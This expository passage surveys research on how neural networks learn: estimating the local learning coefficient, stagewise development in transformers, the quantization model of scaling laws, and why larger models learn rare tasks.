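### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large network. Edmund Lau and colleagues devised an estimator that instead samples settings near the trained weights:

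estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss of the trained network)

The sampler starts at the trained weights. Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, adds random noise and pulls them back towards the starting point. The factor β sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss, and the constant γ sets the strength of the pull.

If the loss rises as a square in some direction and the pull is negligible, the average extra loss from that direction is 1/(2nβ), whether the rise is steep or shallow. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the direction's contribution to λ. With the pull included, the contribution becomes

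½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

where μ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. This follows from a formula in Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. If nβμ is ten times γ, the direction contributes 0.45, and if it is a tenth of γ, only 0.05. The estimate therefore depends on the sampler's settings as well as on the network.

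Researchers choose these settings largely by trial and error. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) rejects settings if the loss spikes during sampling, doesn't level off, or levels off at different values in separate runs. It is still unclear how robust this procedure is.

### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers, one of which was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided the language model's training into stages at the points where the λ curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure.

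| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated λ | Main development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens, and starts to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Some attention heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Completes a circuit that continues sequences seen earlier in the text |
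| 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No major change found |

The other transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. Its λ rose by 149 while it learned to use the examples. Over the next two stages λ fell by 56, and the model got worse on unusually large inputs, although it still improved slightly on typical ones. Many weights in its final layers shrank to zero during this time. Hoogland and colleagues suspect this explains part of the fall in λ, because the output no longer depended on many of the other parameters.

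Independent training runs went through similar stages. But the five stages cover the whole of training, so any new behaviour must fall into one of them. It is more informative when a behaviour changes close to a boundary between stages. For example, the language model's predictions came closest to the frequencies of token pairs at around the end of the first stage. Some developments matched the boundaries less closely. The attention heads of the later circuit began to work together in the second stage, before this was measurable in their attention patterns or the model's outputs.

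Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence suggestive because they did not test whether changes in λ cause changes in behaviour or the reverse. Nobody has explained why λ falls when it does. In the free-energy example, the new solution has a higher λ than the old one, though a fall in λ at the same loss would also lower the free energy.

A single value of λ for the whole network can also hide what individual parts are doing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates λ for separate attention heads in a two-layer transformer and uses it to follow the heads as they specialise.

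### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated λ for released Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The true values are unknown for models like these, so they checked the estimates against how far they could compress each model. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a code exists that needs only about λ log n nats more to transmit n examples than a code based on the true distribution. A less formal argument suggests that storing each weight should take about

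(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits

if the loss may rise by at most ε. A solution with a low λ should therefore survive coarser rounding.

To test this, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats. Copies of a model with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding. Over a wide range of training, a straight-line fit accounted for 98% of the variation.

This shows that the estimates contain information about the models, but the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Both quantities rose during training, which alone would produce a strong correlation, and the fits leave out some of the saved copies.

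The absolute values can't be taken literally, because the estimates of λ were only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters. With a λ of 500, the formula gives the largest model less than a millionth of a bit per weight, but a weight needs one bit to store even a choice between two values. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are unrealistic and depend on β, so they compare only copies of the same model under fixed settings.

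In models with 160 million parameters or more, the estimated λ rose smoothly during training, but Baherwani and colleagues found abilities that appeared abruptly in Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. Estimating λ for a whole model may miss such changes for the same reason the average loss does, or Urdshals and colleagues may have estimated it at too few points.

### Bracket matching in Pythia-1B

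Ji and colleagues, who are not part of the group behind the earlier studies, asked whether the data constrain an individual component's weights more tightly as that component becomes more important for an ability.

They examined all 154 saved copies of Pythia-1B. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one feed-forward block, for a total of 144 components. It read strings of nested brackets and had to supply the correct closing bracket, such as ")" after "( [ ]".

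They first identified a circuit of 26 components through interventions, without using the geometry. Removing the part of the components' output that tracked open brackets lowered accuracy from 61% to 15%. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy between 58% and 63%.

They then measured the causal effect and curvature of every component in every copy. The causal effect is how much the model's predictions change when the component's output is set to zero. The curvature is how much the predictions change, on average, after tiny random shifts in the component's weights. Curvature adds up how steeply the loss rises in every direction, whereas λ counts the constrained directions.

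Changes in curvature from one copy to the next tended to accompany changes in causal effect. After adjustment for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step, the median rank correlation across components was 0.51, and it was positive for 97% of them. But most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's causal effect with the median effect of all components, the correlation was still 0.50. It was also nearly as high outside the circuit (0.49) as inside it (0.56). Curvature is therefore a much better guide to when the model as a whole is changing than to where the bracket ability is forming.

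A measure closer to λ, which counts the constrained directions, was more specific to each component. Its changes had a median correlation of 0.47 with changes in causal effect outside the circuit, but only 0.09 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components mostly grew stronger in directions that were already constrained, which makes the loss steeper without raising the count. If the explanation is right, λ could change when a new structure forms but not reflect most of its later growth.

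The experiment could not test whether the geometry reveals a sudden ability, because Pythia-1B learned to match brackets gradually and only partly. Its final accuracy was 59.5%. In 77% of its errors, it predicted another opening bracket, which was usually a legal continuation. Among the four types of closing bracket, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

Studying an ability that appears suddenly might not have given a clearer result for individual components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that accuracy can jump even when every component changes gradually.

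The match between geometry and causal effect also depended on the text. In the final copy, the components' ranking by estimated λ had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by causal effect on the artificial strings. On brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit, the correlation was 0.16. When they changed the size of the random shifts and how these were scaled to the weights, the two correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56, so part of the disagreement may come from the choice of scale.

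### Does the sampler stay close enough?

The local learning coefficient, λ, describes the loss near a trained network's weights, but the sampler used to estimate it may move far from them. Ji and colleagues tested the sampler on Pythia-1B with the settings of a standard software package. By the end of a run, it had typically moved the weights by at least three times their usual size. No run ended in the region where the model's predictions were preserved, and most of the estimates were negative, although λ cannot be. When the pull towards the trained weights was strong enough to keep the sampler in that region, the loss had almost no influence on the samples.

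Urdshals and colleagues used different settings and an adaptive sampler, which adjusts its steps to each weight, so these numbers don't carry over directly to their work. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared sampling methods on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, for which λ can be calculated exactly, and found that adaptive samplers gave the best estimates. But these networks only multiply and add, so good results on them don't guarantee good results on a language model.

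Even toy models give mixed results in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025). For two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r neurons in between, λ should be 100r − 0.5r². The curve that best fitted the estimates had corresponding terms of 87.3r − 0.43r², which has the right shape but is somewhat low.

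The estimates were also too low for polynomials, where every coefficient should count. A likely explanation is that high powers of a number below 1 are almost zero, so their coefficients barely affect the loss and the sampler misses them. The polynomials also went up to degree 1,000 with only 500 data points, which leaves some coefficients undetermined. Lakkapragada instead suggests that different coefficients can give the same function when the inputs are restricted to a short interval, but two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have identical coefficients.

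### Is gradient descent close enough to Bayesian inference?

The free-energy formula describes how a posterior changes as the number of examples grows. But training moves a neural network along a single path through parameter space, and training steps are not the same as examples. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, trained networks generalised better than typical networks that fitted the same data, so the results of training can differ from those of the posterior.

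Bayesian inference and gradient descent can also behave alike. Hoogland and colleagues cite an earlier study of small autoencoders, which are networks that compress and reconstruct their input. Both methods switched rapidly between ways of encoding the data, and the estimated λ changed suddenly at the switches.

Wang and Murfet tried to use the theory to control what a network learns. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two rules fitted perfectly. One rule requires the brackets to be properly nested, and the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string ")(" satisfies only the second rule.

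Since both rules have the same loss, the posterior should favour the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet calculated which training strings affected the two rules' λ most differently. When they changed how often those strings appeared and retrained the networks, the proportion that learned each rule shifted as intended. In a language model with 3 million parameters, they used a similar method to speed up or delay the formation of the circuit that continues earlier sequences.

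These interventions are stronger evidence than a match in timing, but changing the data could also affect how quickly gradient descent learns each rule. Some networks still learned one rule while others learned the other. If λ differed by just 1, the posterior odds after 100,000 examples would be 100,000 to 1, so almost every network should learn the same rule. Either the two values were very close, or training doesn't sample freely from the posterior. Wang and Murfet treat the correspondence as a hypothesis.

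The formula is also exact only in the limit of unlimited data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects that the approximation errors could be enormous for a network with very many parameters and a finite data set.

### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

The best-known criticism accepts the comparison with Bayesian inference. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory doesn't explain generalisation, because a solution with a low λ need not compute a simple function. Skalse's example is a redundant model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials. A model with one parameter can make the same point:

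f(x) = (1 + w³)x²

At w = 0, the model computes x². Near that point, the function changes in proportion to w³, so the squared error rises as w⁶ and λ is 1/6. At w = −1, the model outputs zero for every x, and the squared error rises as (w + 1)², so λ is 1/2. Because its λ is lower, x² is simpler by this measure than a function that is always zero.

Daniel Murfet, a co-author of several of the studies above, replied that λ measures how hard it is, within a particular model, to refine an approximate solution, and was never meant to measure the simplicity of a function in itself. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than it needs can generalise at all. He agreed that it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data, but reduces that puzzle to why they have a low λ on such data.

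Skalse accepted this account of the disagreement. Like Wilson, he would look for the answer in how much of parameter space simple functions occupy. He expects low λ and simplicity to go together in neural networks, but he treats this as an extra assumption about networks rather than a consequence of the theory. Sterkenburg and colleagues made a similar objection to compression bounds.

A small experiment by Lakkapragada shows that a low λ doesn't always identify the better solution. On a wave-shaped curve, a wide network intended to memorise had a lower estimated λ than a compact model designed to generalise. The two had different architectures, so λ may still be useful for comparing solutions within the same network.

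### Can it predict the timing?

Murfet and Skalse agree that the theory is more promising for explaining sudden changes during training than for explaining generalisation. Lakkapragada tested whether free energy could explain how long a network takes to grok. The hypothesis came from chemistry, where the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy difference.

Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Lakkapragada says the relation between the change in free energy and the logarithm of the delay is consistent with the hypothesis, but the fit was weak. In a second kind of toy network, the direction of the relation depended on how transitions were detected. Even with a close fit, the calculation could not have forecast grokking, because it uses a λ measured after the network has generalised.

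## Do abilities come as separate units learned in order of use?

If abilities appeared in the order in which the training text requires them, one could forecast an ability before any network had it. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a theory. It supposes that a network's knowledge consists of indivisible units, called quanta after Max Planck's quanta of energy. A quantum could be a fact, a skill such as continuing a numbered list, or an algorithm such as addition.

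In this theory, a network has either learned a quantum or not. It learns the most useful quanta first, so a larger network has all the quanta of a smaller one, plus some rarer ones. The theory also assumes that a power law describes how often text requires each quantum.

### From separate steps to a smooth curve

Number the quanta 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most to the least often needed. The share of predictions that need quantum k is

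p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. The divisor ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. Michaud and colleagues assume that each prediction needs only one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on that prediction from b to a. Once a network has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

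Replacing the sum in brackets with an integral gives about n^−α / (α·ζ(α+1)), so the loss above the minimum, a, falls as the power law n^−α.

If α is 1, the most common quantum accounts for 61% of all predictions, the second for 15% and the hundredth for 0.006%.

| Quanta learned | Share of predictions that need a quantum not yet learned |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 0.3% |
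| 1,000 | 0.06% |

Every improvement is a jump, but after the first few quanta the jumps are too small to see on a graph of average loss.

To connect this with the usual scaling laws, suppose that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters. The number of quanta a network can hold is then proportional to its parameter count N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. Suppose also that a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A network trained on D examples then learns every quantum for which Dp_k is at least τ, so the number of quanta grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). If α is 1, learning ten times as many quanta takes ten times the parameters but a hundred times the data, because the additional quanta are rarer in the data.

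In the earlier example, three-digit sums accounted for one token in a million. If α is 1 and addition is a single quantum, it would be about the 780th most used. A network with room for 780 quanta would learn it from τ million training tokens. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting abilities from such frequencies, but the forecast depends heavily on α. If α were 0.35, addition would be roughly the 11,000th quantum.

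The theory also suggests why some test scores jump and others rise gradually. Scores should jump when a test depends on one quantum, or on several with similar frequencies, and rise gradually when it depends on quanta of very different frequencies.

### Five hundred parity tasks

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on multitask sparse parity, the artificial problem of odd and even bit counts described earlier. Each of the 500 tasks depends on its own set of three positions in a 100-bit string, and additional input bits identify the task. Task frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4.

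The researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The loss on each task stayed level for a while and then dropped, and these drops came roughly in order of the tasks' frequency, most frequent first. Averaged over all the tasks, the loss fell smoothly as a power law in network size, amount of data and training time.

The exponents did not quite match the theory. Rare tasks took less extra time to learn than the theory predicted, so the loss fell with training steps at an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. The exponent for network size was below α when α was small and above it when α was large.

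Parity also favours all-or-nothing learning. A network that has found two of the three relevant bits still does no better than chance, because the answer depends on the third bit as well. The experiment shows that separate units can produce a smooth scaling law, but language may not consist of such units.

In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) introduced the simple linear model of parity skills described earlier and worked out how such skills grow under gradient descent. Each skill follows the same S-shaped curve as a component in a deep linear network, but with training time multiplied by the skill's frequency, p_k. A skill that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as long to learn. This relation, which Michaud and colleagues had assumed, follows from the model's training equations.

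The curve also qualifies the claim that a network either has a quantum or lacks it. If a skill starts at a thousandth of its full strength, it grows from 10% to 90% while training time roughly doubles. This growth looks sudden on a logarithmic time axis, but it can take a large part of the training run for a rare skill.

A real network has to discover each skill before it can strengthen it. Nam and colleagues found that a network with one skill learned it about 22 times more slowly than the simple model. They used this one correction to predict how all the skills would grow in a network with five. Their exponents for parameters, data and training time agree with those of Michaud and colleagues. They also derive an exponent of −α/(α+2) for computation. When α is 1, reducing the loss tenfold takes ten times the parameters and a hundred times the steps, so it takes a thousand times the computation.

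### Searching for quanta in Pythia

The pattern is less clear in language models. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions depend on several quanta, much as some inherited traits depend on several genes. They acknowledge that it may be simpler to assume a smooth underlying process. The sharp drops might also be noise, because each model size had only one training run.

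Michaud and colleagues then tried to find individual quanta in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly and with confidence. For each token, they calculated the gradient, which lists how the loss on that token would change with each parameter. If the model uses the same internal components for two predictions, the two gradients should be similar, so they sorted the tokens into 400 clusters by the similarity of their gradients.

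Many of the clusters made sense, but not all. One contained numbers that continued a sequence. Most contained a single repeated token, but the model usually predicted it for a consistent reason.

Cluster sizes provide a rough test of the power law. Across the Pythia models, loss fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.083. If that is α, cluster size should follow a power law in rank with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

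This is weak support, because the same method gave about −1.1 on the parity tasks, where the true exponent was −1.4. The value of 0.083 also comes from a power law fitted to the whole loss, whereas the theory concerns only the loss above the minimum. The corrected fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' data, which subtracts a minimum loss, has an exponent of 0.35 for model size. That would imply a cluster exponent of −1.35, also within the uncertainty.

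### Skills that wait their turn

In the quantization model, a network learns all its quanta at once, each at a speed that depends on its frequency. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a network can instead learn skills one after another. They trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, whereas the quantization model predicts ten times as long. The network began to improve rapidly on the rarer task just after it finished learning the common one, which the researchers call the Domino effect.

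Their explanation is based on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a rare skill always causes small changes. Adam, a widely used optimiser, partly evens out the size of the changes. In an extreme version of Adam, every weight moves by the same amount, and the gradient determines only the direction. A common skill has a larger gradient than a rare one, so at first it determines almost all the directions. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's gradient vanishes and the next skill can progress at full speed.

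The Domino model simplifies this to a strict queue in which every skill takes equally long, so the network learns the hundredth skill after 100 times as many training steps as the first. If it learned the skills independently and α were 1, the hundredth would take 10,000 times as many steps as the first. Excess loss falls as a power law in training steps, with an exponent of α in the Domino model and α/(α+1) in the quantization model.

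Published scaling laws allow a rough comparison of the two models. If α is 0.35, as the corrected fit for model size suggests, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.26 and the Domino model predicts 0.35. Hoffmann and colleagues' original data exponent, 0.28, was closer to the quantization model's prediction, but the corrected value, 0.37, is closer to the Domino model's. Liu and colleagues don't claim that their model fully describes scaling. A strict queue requires each skill to be far more common than the next. On multitask sparse parity, the best Adam settings gave exponents that tended to fall between the two predictions.

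The same researchers also studied a model in which each skill is a direction in parameter space and there are more skills than parameters, so progress on one skill can help or harm another. When the frequency of skill k was proportional to 1/k, the loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.34, close to the value for language models. The Domino and quantization models predict an exponent of 0 in that case. Skills in the parameter-space model improve gradually, so a realistic scaling exponent doesn't require all-or-nothing learning.

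### Why the frequencies might follow a power law

None of these accounts explains the power law in the frequencies. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives it from the structure of the data. Brill represents all possible inputs as points on a grid with many dimensions, links two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right answer for both, and treats the links as random. Percolation theory, a branch of physics and mathematics, describes the clusters that such links form.

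Each cluster is a quantum, because one function covers all its points. All clusters are limited in size when links are rare, but a single giant cluster dominates when links are common. At the threshold between these cases, cluster sizes follow a power law, and α equals 1 on a grid with at least six dimensions.

Brill's quanta can be partly learned. The error on a cluster falls gradually as the network devotes more capacity to it, and the best strategy is to divide the capacity among many clusters at once. For a common type of network, the kth-largest cluster gets a share proportional to 1/k, so the tenth-largest gets a tenth as much as the largest. Clusters below a certain size get none until the network grows. Under this theory, a new ability can start at a definite model size and then improve slowly.

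Above the threshold, the theory no longer involves quanta. The network approximates one large function more and more finely, and the loss still follows a power law. Brill argues that useful data sets should lie near the threshold, because there is little to generalise far below it and learning is very inefficient far above it, but the theory does not require them to lie there.

The experiments used simulated clusters and a simple method that predicts from the nearest known point. The results matched the theory, but the experiments didn't use neural networks or text. For language models, an α of 1 gives a data exponent of 0.5, compared with the measured 0.37. The predicted exponent for model size ranges from about 0.39 to 1, depending on how a network's usable capacity grows with its parameters, which Brill leaves open.

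### Model size and data as a joint limit

Hoffmann and colleagues' law adds one term for model size and another for data, so a given increase in data should lower the loss equally for small and large models. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, repeating the text many times. They found that larger models gained more from additional text, contrary to the law.

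The quantization model suggests a reason. A small network has no room for the rarer quanta that additional text could teach it. Suppose the number of quanta learned, n, depends on both limits through 1/n = A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)), where U is the number of different tokens. The loss is then

L = L₀ + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

Xu and colleagues add a constant ρ to control how sharply one limit gives way to the other:

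L = L₀ + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

They call this version SoftQ. Setting ρ to 1 gives the previous formula, and with a very large ρ only the tighter limit matters. The table shows each law's typical error in nats, first for all 20 combinations of model size and amount of data. It then shows the error for the five models trained on 400 million tokens, when the researchers fitted each law only to the runs with less text.

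| Law | Fitted constants | Error on all 20 combinations | Error on the held-out 400-million-token runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' form | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

SoftQ also fitted best on another group's training runs. These results are good evidence that model size and data limit the same thing, at least for small models and repeated text. They are little help in judging whether that thing comes in separate units, because the formulas would be the same if n were a continuous amount of knowledge.

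### Looking for the steps directly

Evidence for separate units has to come from measurements more detailed than the average loss. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra found separate steps by splitting the loss into groups of examples. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) point out in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* that a sudden improvement on one group may come from several partial changes instead of one new unit.

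A revised account of the order of learning predicts that the time needed to learn a quantum, or separate unit of ability, is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency. The difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. For example, x⁸ is easier to learn after squaring. In an experiment with 64 parity tasks of similar difficulty, more frequent tasks were generally learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. The fall in the average loss was about 23 times as wide as the typical fall on a single task.

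Minniti and colleagues looked for quanta in a less artificial setting by training a small transformer to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. They measured how much each training interval helped each prediction, then looked for groups of predictions that improved together and found 13 candidate quanta. Some formed almost at once, and the rest mostly formed in separate bursts between steps 250 and 1,500. The method didn't require the improvements to be sudden.

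The researchers built a second model from these candidates, with 36% of the transformer's parameters. It made the same prediction as the transformer 85% of the time. The second model contains 39 small output units, and the researchers tried to describe when each was active using one or two simple properties, such as the preceding word or the position in the answer. The best description scored above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 23 units. The other 16 had no comparably good description, although the task follows a short, well-known procedure. Recognising a quantum would be harder still in natural language, where nobody has a list of the correct procedures.

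The number of quanta also depends on the analysis. The researchers stopped at 13 because the next candidate explained less than 3% of the original variation, and a finer analysis used 22. Similarly, Michaud and colleagues chose the number of clusters in Pythia themselves.

### What would count against the model

The quantization model can accommodate much contrary evidence. A smooth curve may reflect many quanta, and a skill learned out of order may be harder than it looks. A strict test requires researchers to establish the frequency and difficulty of the quanta before training.

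Researchers could put rare artificial tasks of equal difficulty into the training text at known frequencies. If models regularly learned the rarer tasks first, frequency could not explain the order of learning.

Michaud and colleagues suggest repeating the training with different random seeds. Near the threshold for a single quantum, each trained network should either have the ability or lack it, and only the average over runs should change smoothly with model size. If every run improved by the same small amounts, the ability would not be a single quantum. Zhao and colleagues' networks for adding long numbers mostly succeeded or failed outright, which fits the idea of separate units. But networks of equal size trained on the same kind of data did not all learn the same quanta, which makes a strict order of learning doubtful in that case.

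Researchers could also check whether the same quanta appear in separate runs, and whether disabling one in the original network damages only the predictions that supposedly depend on it. If not, the quanta are probably products of the analysis. Minniti and colleagues say both checks will be necessary before anyone applies their method to less structured tasks.

Finally, estimates of α from model size, data and the frequencies of the quanta should all agree for the same text. So far they differ widely. The Pythia models gave 0.083 and the corrected fit for model size gives 0.35, while the data exponent in Xu and colleagues' fit implies about 0.14. These estimates don't yet refute the model, because they use different text and different assumptions about the minimum loss. A fair test would estimate α in all three ways from one set of training runs.

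## Why do larger models learn tasks that smaller ones do not?

In the quantization model, a larger network learns more because it has room for rarer quanta. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) studies how tasks compete for that room during training. It looks at tasks that a small network can learn, but fails to learn when they are rare in the training mixture.

### Loss that more data cannot remove

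One argument starts from the scaling law, which gives a model's loss as L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. As D grows without limit, the last term vanishes, but A/N^α stays the same. Part of a small model's excess loss above L₀ therefore remains even after unlimited training.

In the corrected fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' data, the model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens discussed earlier has a loss about 0.36 nats above the minimum. A model with 3 billion parameters could match it by training on about 470 billion tokens, and one with 1.5 billion would need about 5.4 trillion. A model with fewer than about 1 billion parameters could never match it, because its A/N^α term alone exceeds 0.36.

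Huang and colleagues treat this argument only as motivation, since the law may not hold for unlimited data. They quote an exponent of 0.46 for model size, while the corrected fit gives 0.35, but the argument works with either value. The argument does not determine what the remaining loss consists of. A small model might predict everything slightly worse, or do well on common tasks and fail completely at rare ones.

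### Which features a network keeps

The experiment used a toy network that learns up to 32 tasks at once. The input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and each task is to output certain combinations of them, called features. No two tasks share a feature. A layer of N neurons compresses the input, and each task has its own output layer, which takes the compressed version as input. All the layers are linear.

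A feature's strength, λ, is the squared error on its task when the network leaves the feature out. If the task makes up a share π of the training data, the omission adds πλ to the average loss, and Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility. They prove that a network with room for N features reaches the lowest average loss by keeping the N with the highest utility, so a wider network keeps everything a narrower one does and adds features of lower utility.

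Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and each task has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.059. The rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05 and ranks fifth. Its second feature ranks tenth, behind its first and eight features of the common task.

| Width | Features kept (common, rare) | Common task captured | Rare task captured |
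| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 61% | 0% |
| 4 | 4, 0 | 87% | 0% |
| 5 | 4, 1 | 87% | 61% |
| 10 | 8, 2 | 93% | 76% |
| 16 | 13, 3 | 96% | 83% |

A network of width 4 retains none of the rare task, however long it trains, although it would capture 87% of that task if trained on it alone. Adding a fifth neuron raises the share of the rare task that the network retains from 0% to 61%, but lowers the average loss by only 0.05, slightly less than adding the fourth neuron did.

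Changing the data can have the same effect as adding a neuron. Once the rare task makes up more than 1/17 of the data (about 5.9%), its first feature outranks the common task's fourth, and a network of width 4 keeps that feature. Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold when they varied the share of invented biographies in the training text. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a model more examples of a task may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model.

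The trained networks behaved much as the theorem predicts. In the simplest test, each of 32 tasks had a single feature, so a network should need a width of k to learn the kth most common task. The results matched this prediction as closely as the widths tested could show. Huang and colleagues also trained networks of six widths for a million steps instead of the usual 100,000, and performance on the tasks beyond a network's capacity did not improve.

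When some tasks were more complex than others, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning. A complex task has many features of similar strength, while a simple one depends mainly on its first few. A model could therefore learn the third feature of a rare, complex task before that of a more common, simpler one. Utility still predicted the losses well.

### How common tasks erase rare ones

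The ranking describes the best solution for a given width, but not how training reaches it. Examples of a rare task appear infrequently in training, so the network has to retain what it learns from one example until the next appears.

A simple example is a network with a single neuron and two features, one common and one rare. The neuron starts out aligned with the common feature. A rare example turns it slightly towards the rare feature, which makes its answers on the common task slightly worse. The next common example produces a gradient that turns it back. If θ is the angle by which the neuron has turned and η is the learning rate, each common example multiplies θ by about 1 − 2η. With a learning rate of 0.01, 82% of the turn is left after 10 common examples, 13% after 100 and 0.004% after 500. By the time another rare example comes, the network has lost almost everything it learned from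 the last one.

With two neurons, one can represent the common feature while the other learns the rare one. Because the common task is then already solved, its gradient is weak and barely changes the second neuron, so progress on the rare task accumulates from one example to the next.

In wider networks, Huang and colleagues derive a limit on how hard the common tasks can push:

size of the common tasks' gradient ≤ 2√(uδ)

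Here u is the highest utility of any common feature, and δ is the part of the loss on the common tasks that the network has not yet removed. Dividing δ by 100 divides the largest possible gradient by 10. This is only an upper limit, and a narrow network that has settled on the best features for the common tasks also has a small gradient until a rare example disturbs it.

To separate forgetting from rarity, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so the total number stayed the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each such batch and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks kept more and built on it. Longer gaps harmed learning at every width, but much more in narrow networks. The ranking rule can't explain this result, because utility depends on how often a task appears in total,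 not on when it appears.

### Two new tasks in pretraining

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in language models. They used OLMo, an openly documented model design, and trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two invented tasks into this text.

The researchers picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens appear, followed by one of two labels that shows whether the first number is smaller than the second. For example, in "Address analyze pony", "pony" is the label for "true". In the modular addition task, the third token's number is the sum of the first two, wrapping around after 99. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers kept half for testing. A model can answer the test pairs only if it has learned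 how the tokens relate to one another.

The frequency of the examples ranged from 7.8×10⁻³ to 2.4×10⁻⁸. For the comparison task, the lowest frequency means one example every ten batches of about 4 million tokens. Over a full training run of about 50,000 batches, a model would see around 5,000 examples, or each training pair about once.

Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones did, and they answered pairs they had never seen. Within each training run, the more often a task appeared, the earlier the model generally learned it. Only the larger models grokked modular addition, and only when it appeared relatively often.

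The effect of model size on the comparison task depended on how often the task appeared in training. At frequencies between 2.4×10⁻⁶ and 2.4×10⁻⁵, models of all sizes had about the same loss on the task once they had reached the same loss on ordinary text, though larger models got there sooner. At 2.4×10⁻⁷, or one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another while the larger ones continued, so models with the same loss on ordinary text differed in ability. The larger models also did better at this frequency than smaller ones trained with equal computation. Du and colleagues had found that loss on ordinary text determined test scores regardless of size, but their tests covered subjects that are probably far more common in training text.

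The timing of the examples mattered here too. Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same but varied their spacing, from one in every batch to 10 every 10 batches and up to 100 every 100. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer gaps left the models with a higher loss on the task.

The researchers found that a single direction in the models' first layer encoded the hidden order of the 100 tokens. When they replaced a token's position along this direction with that of another token, the model's answer changed to match in 96% of cases. For modular addition, they found the same kind of waves that Nanda and colleagues had found in a much smaller network. Both kinds of structure were clearer in larger models and in models that had seen the task more often.

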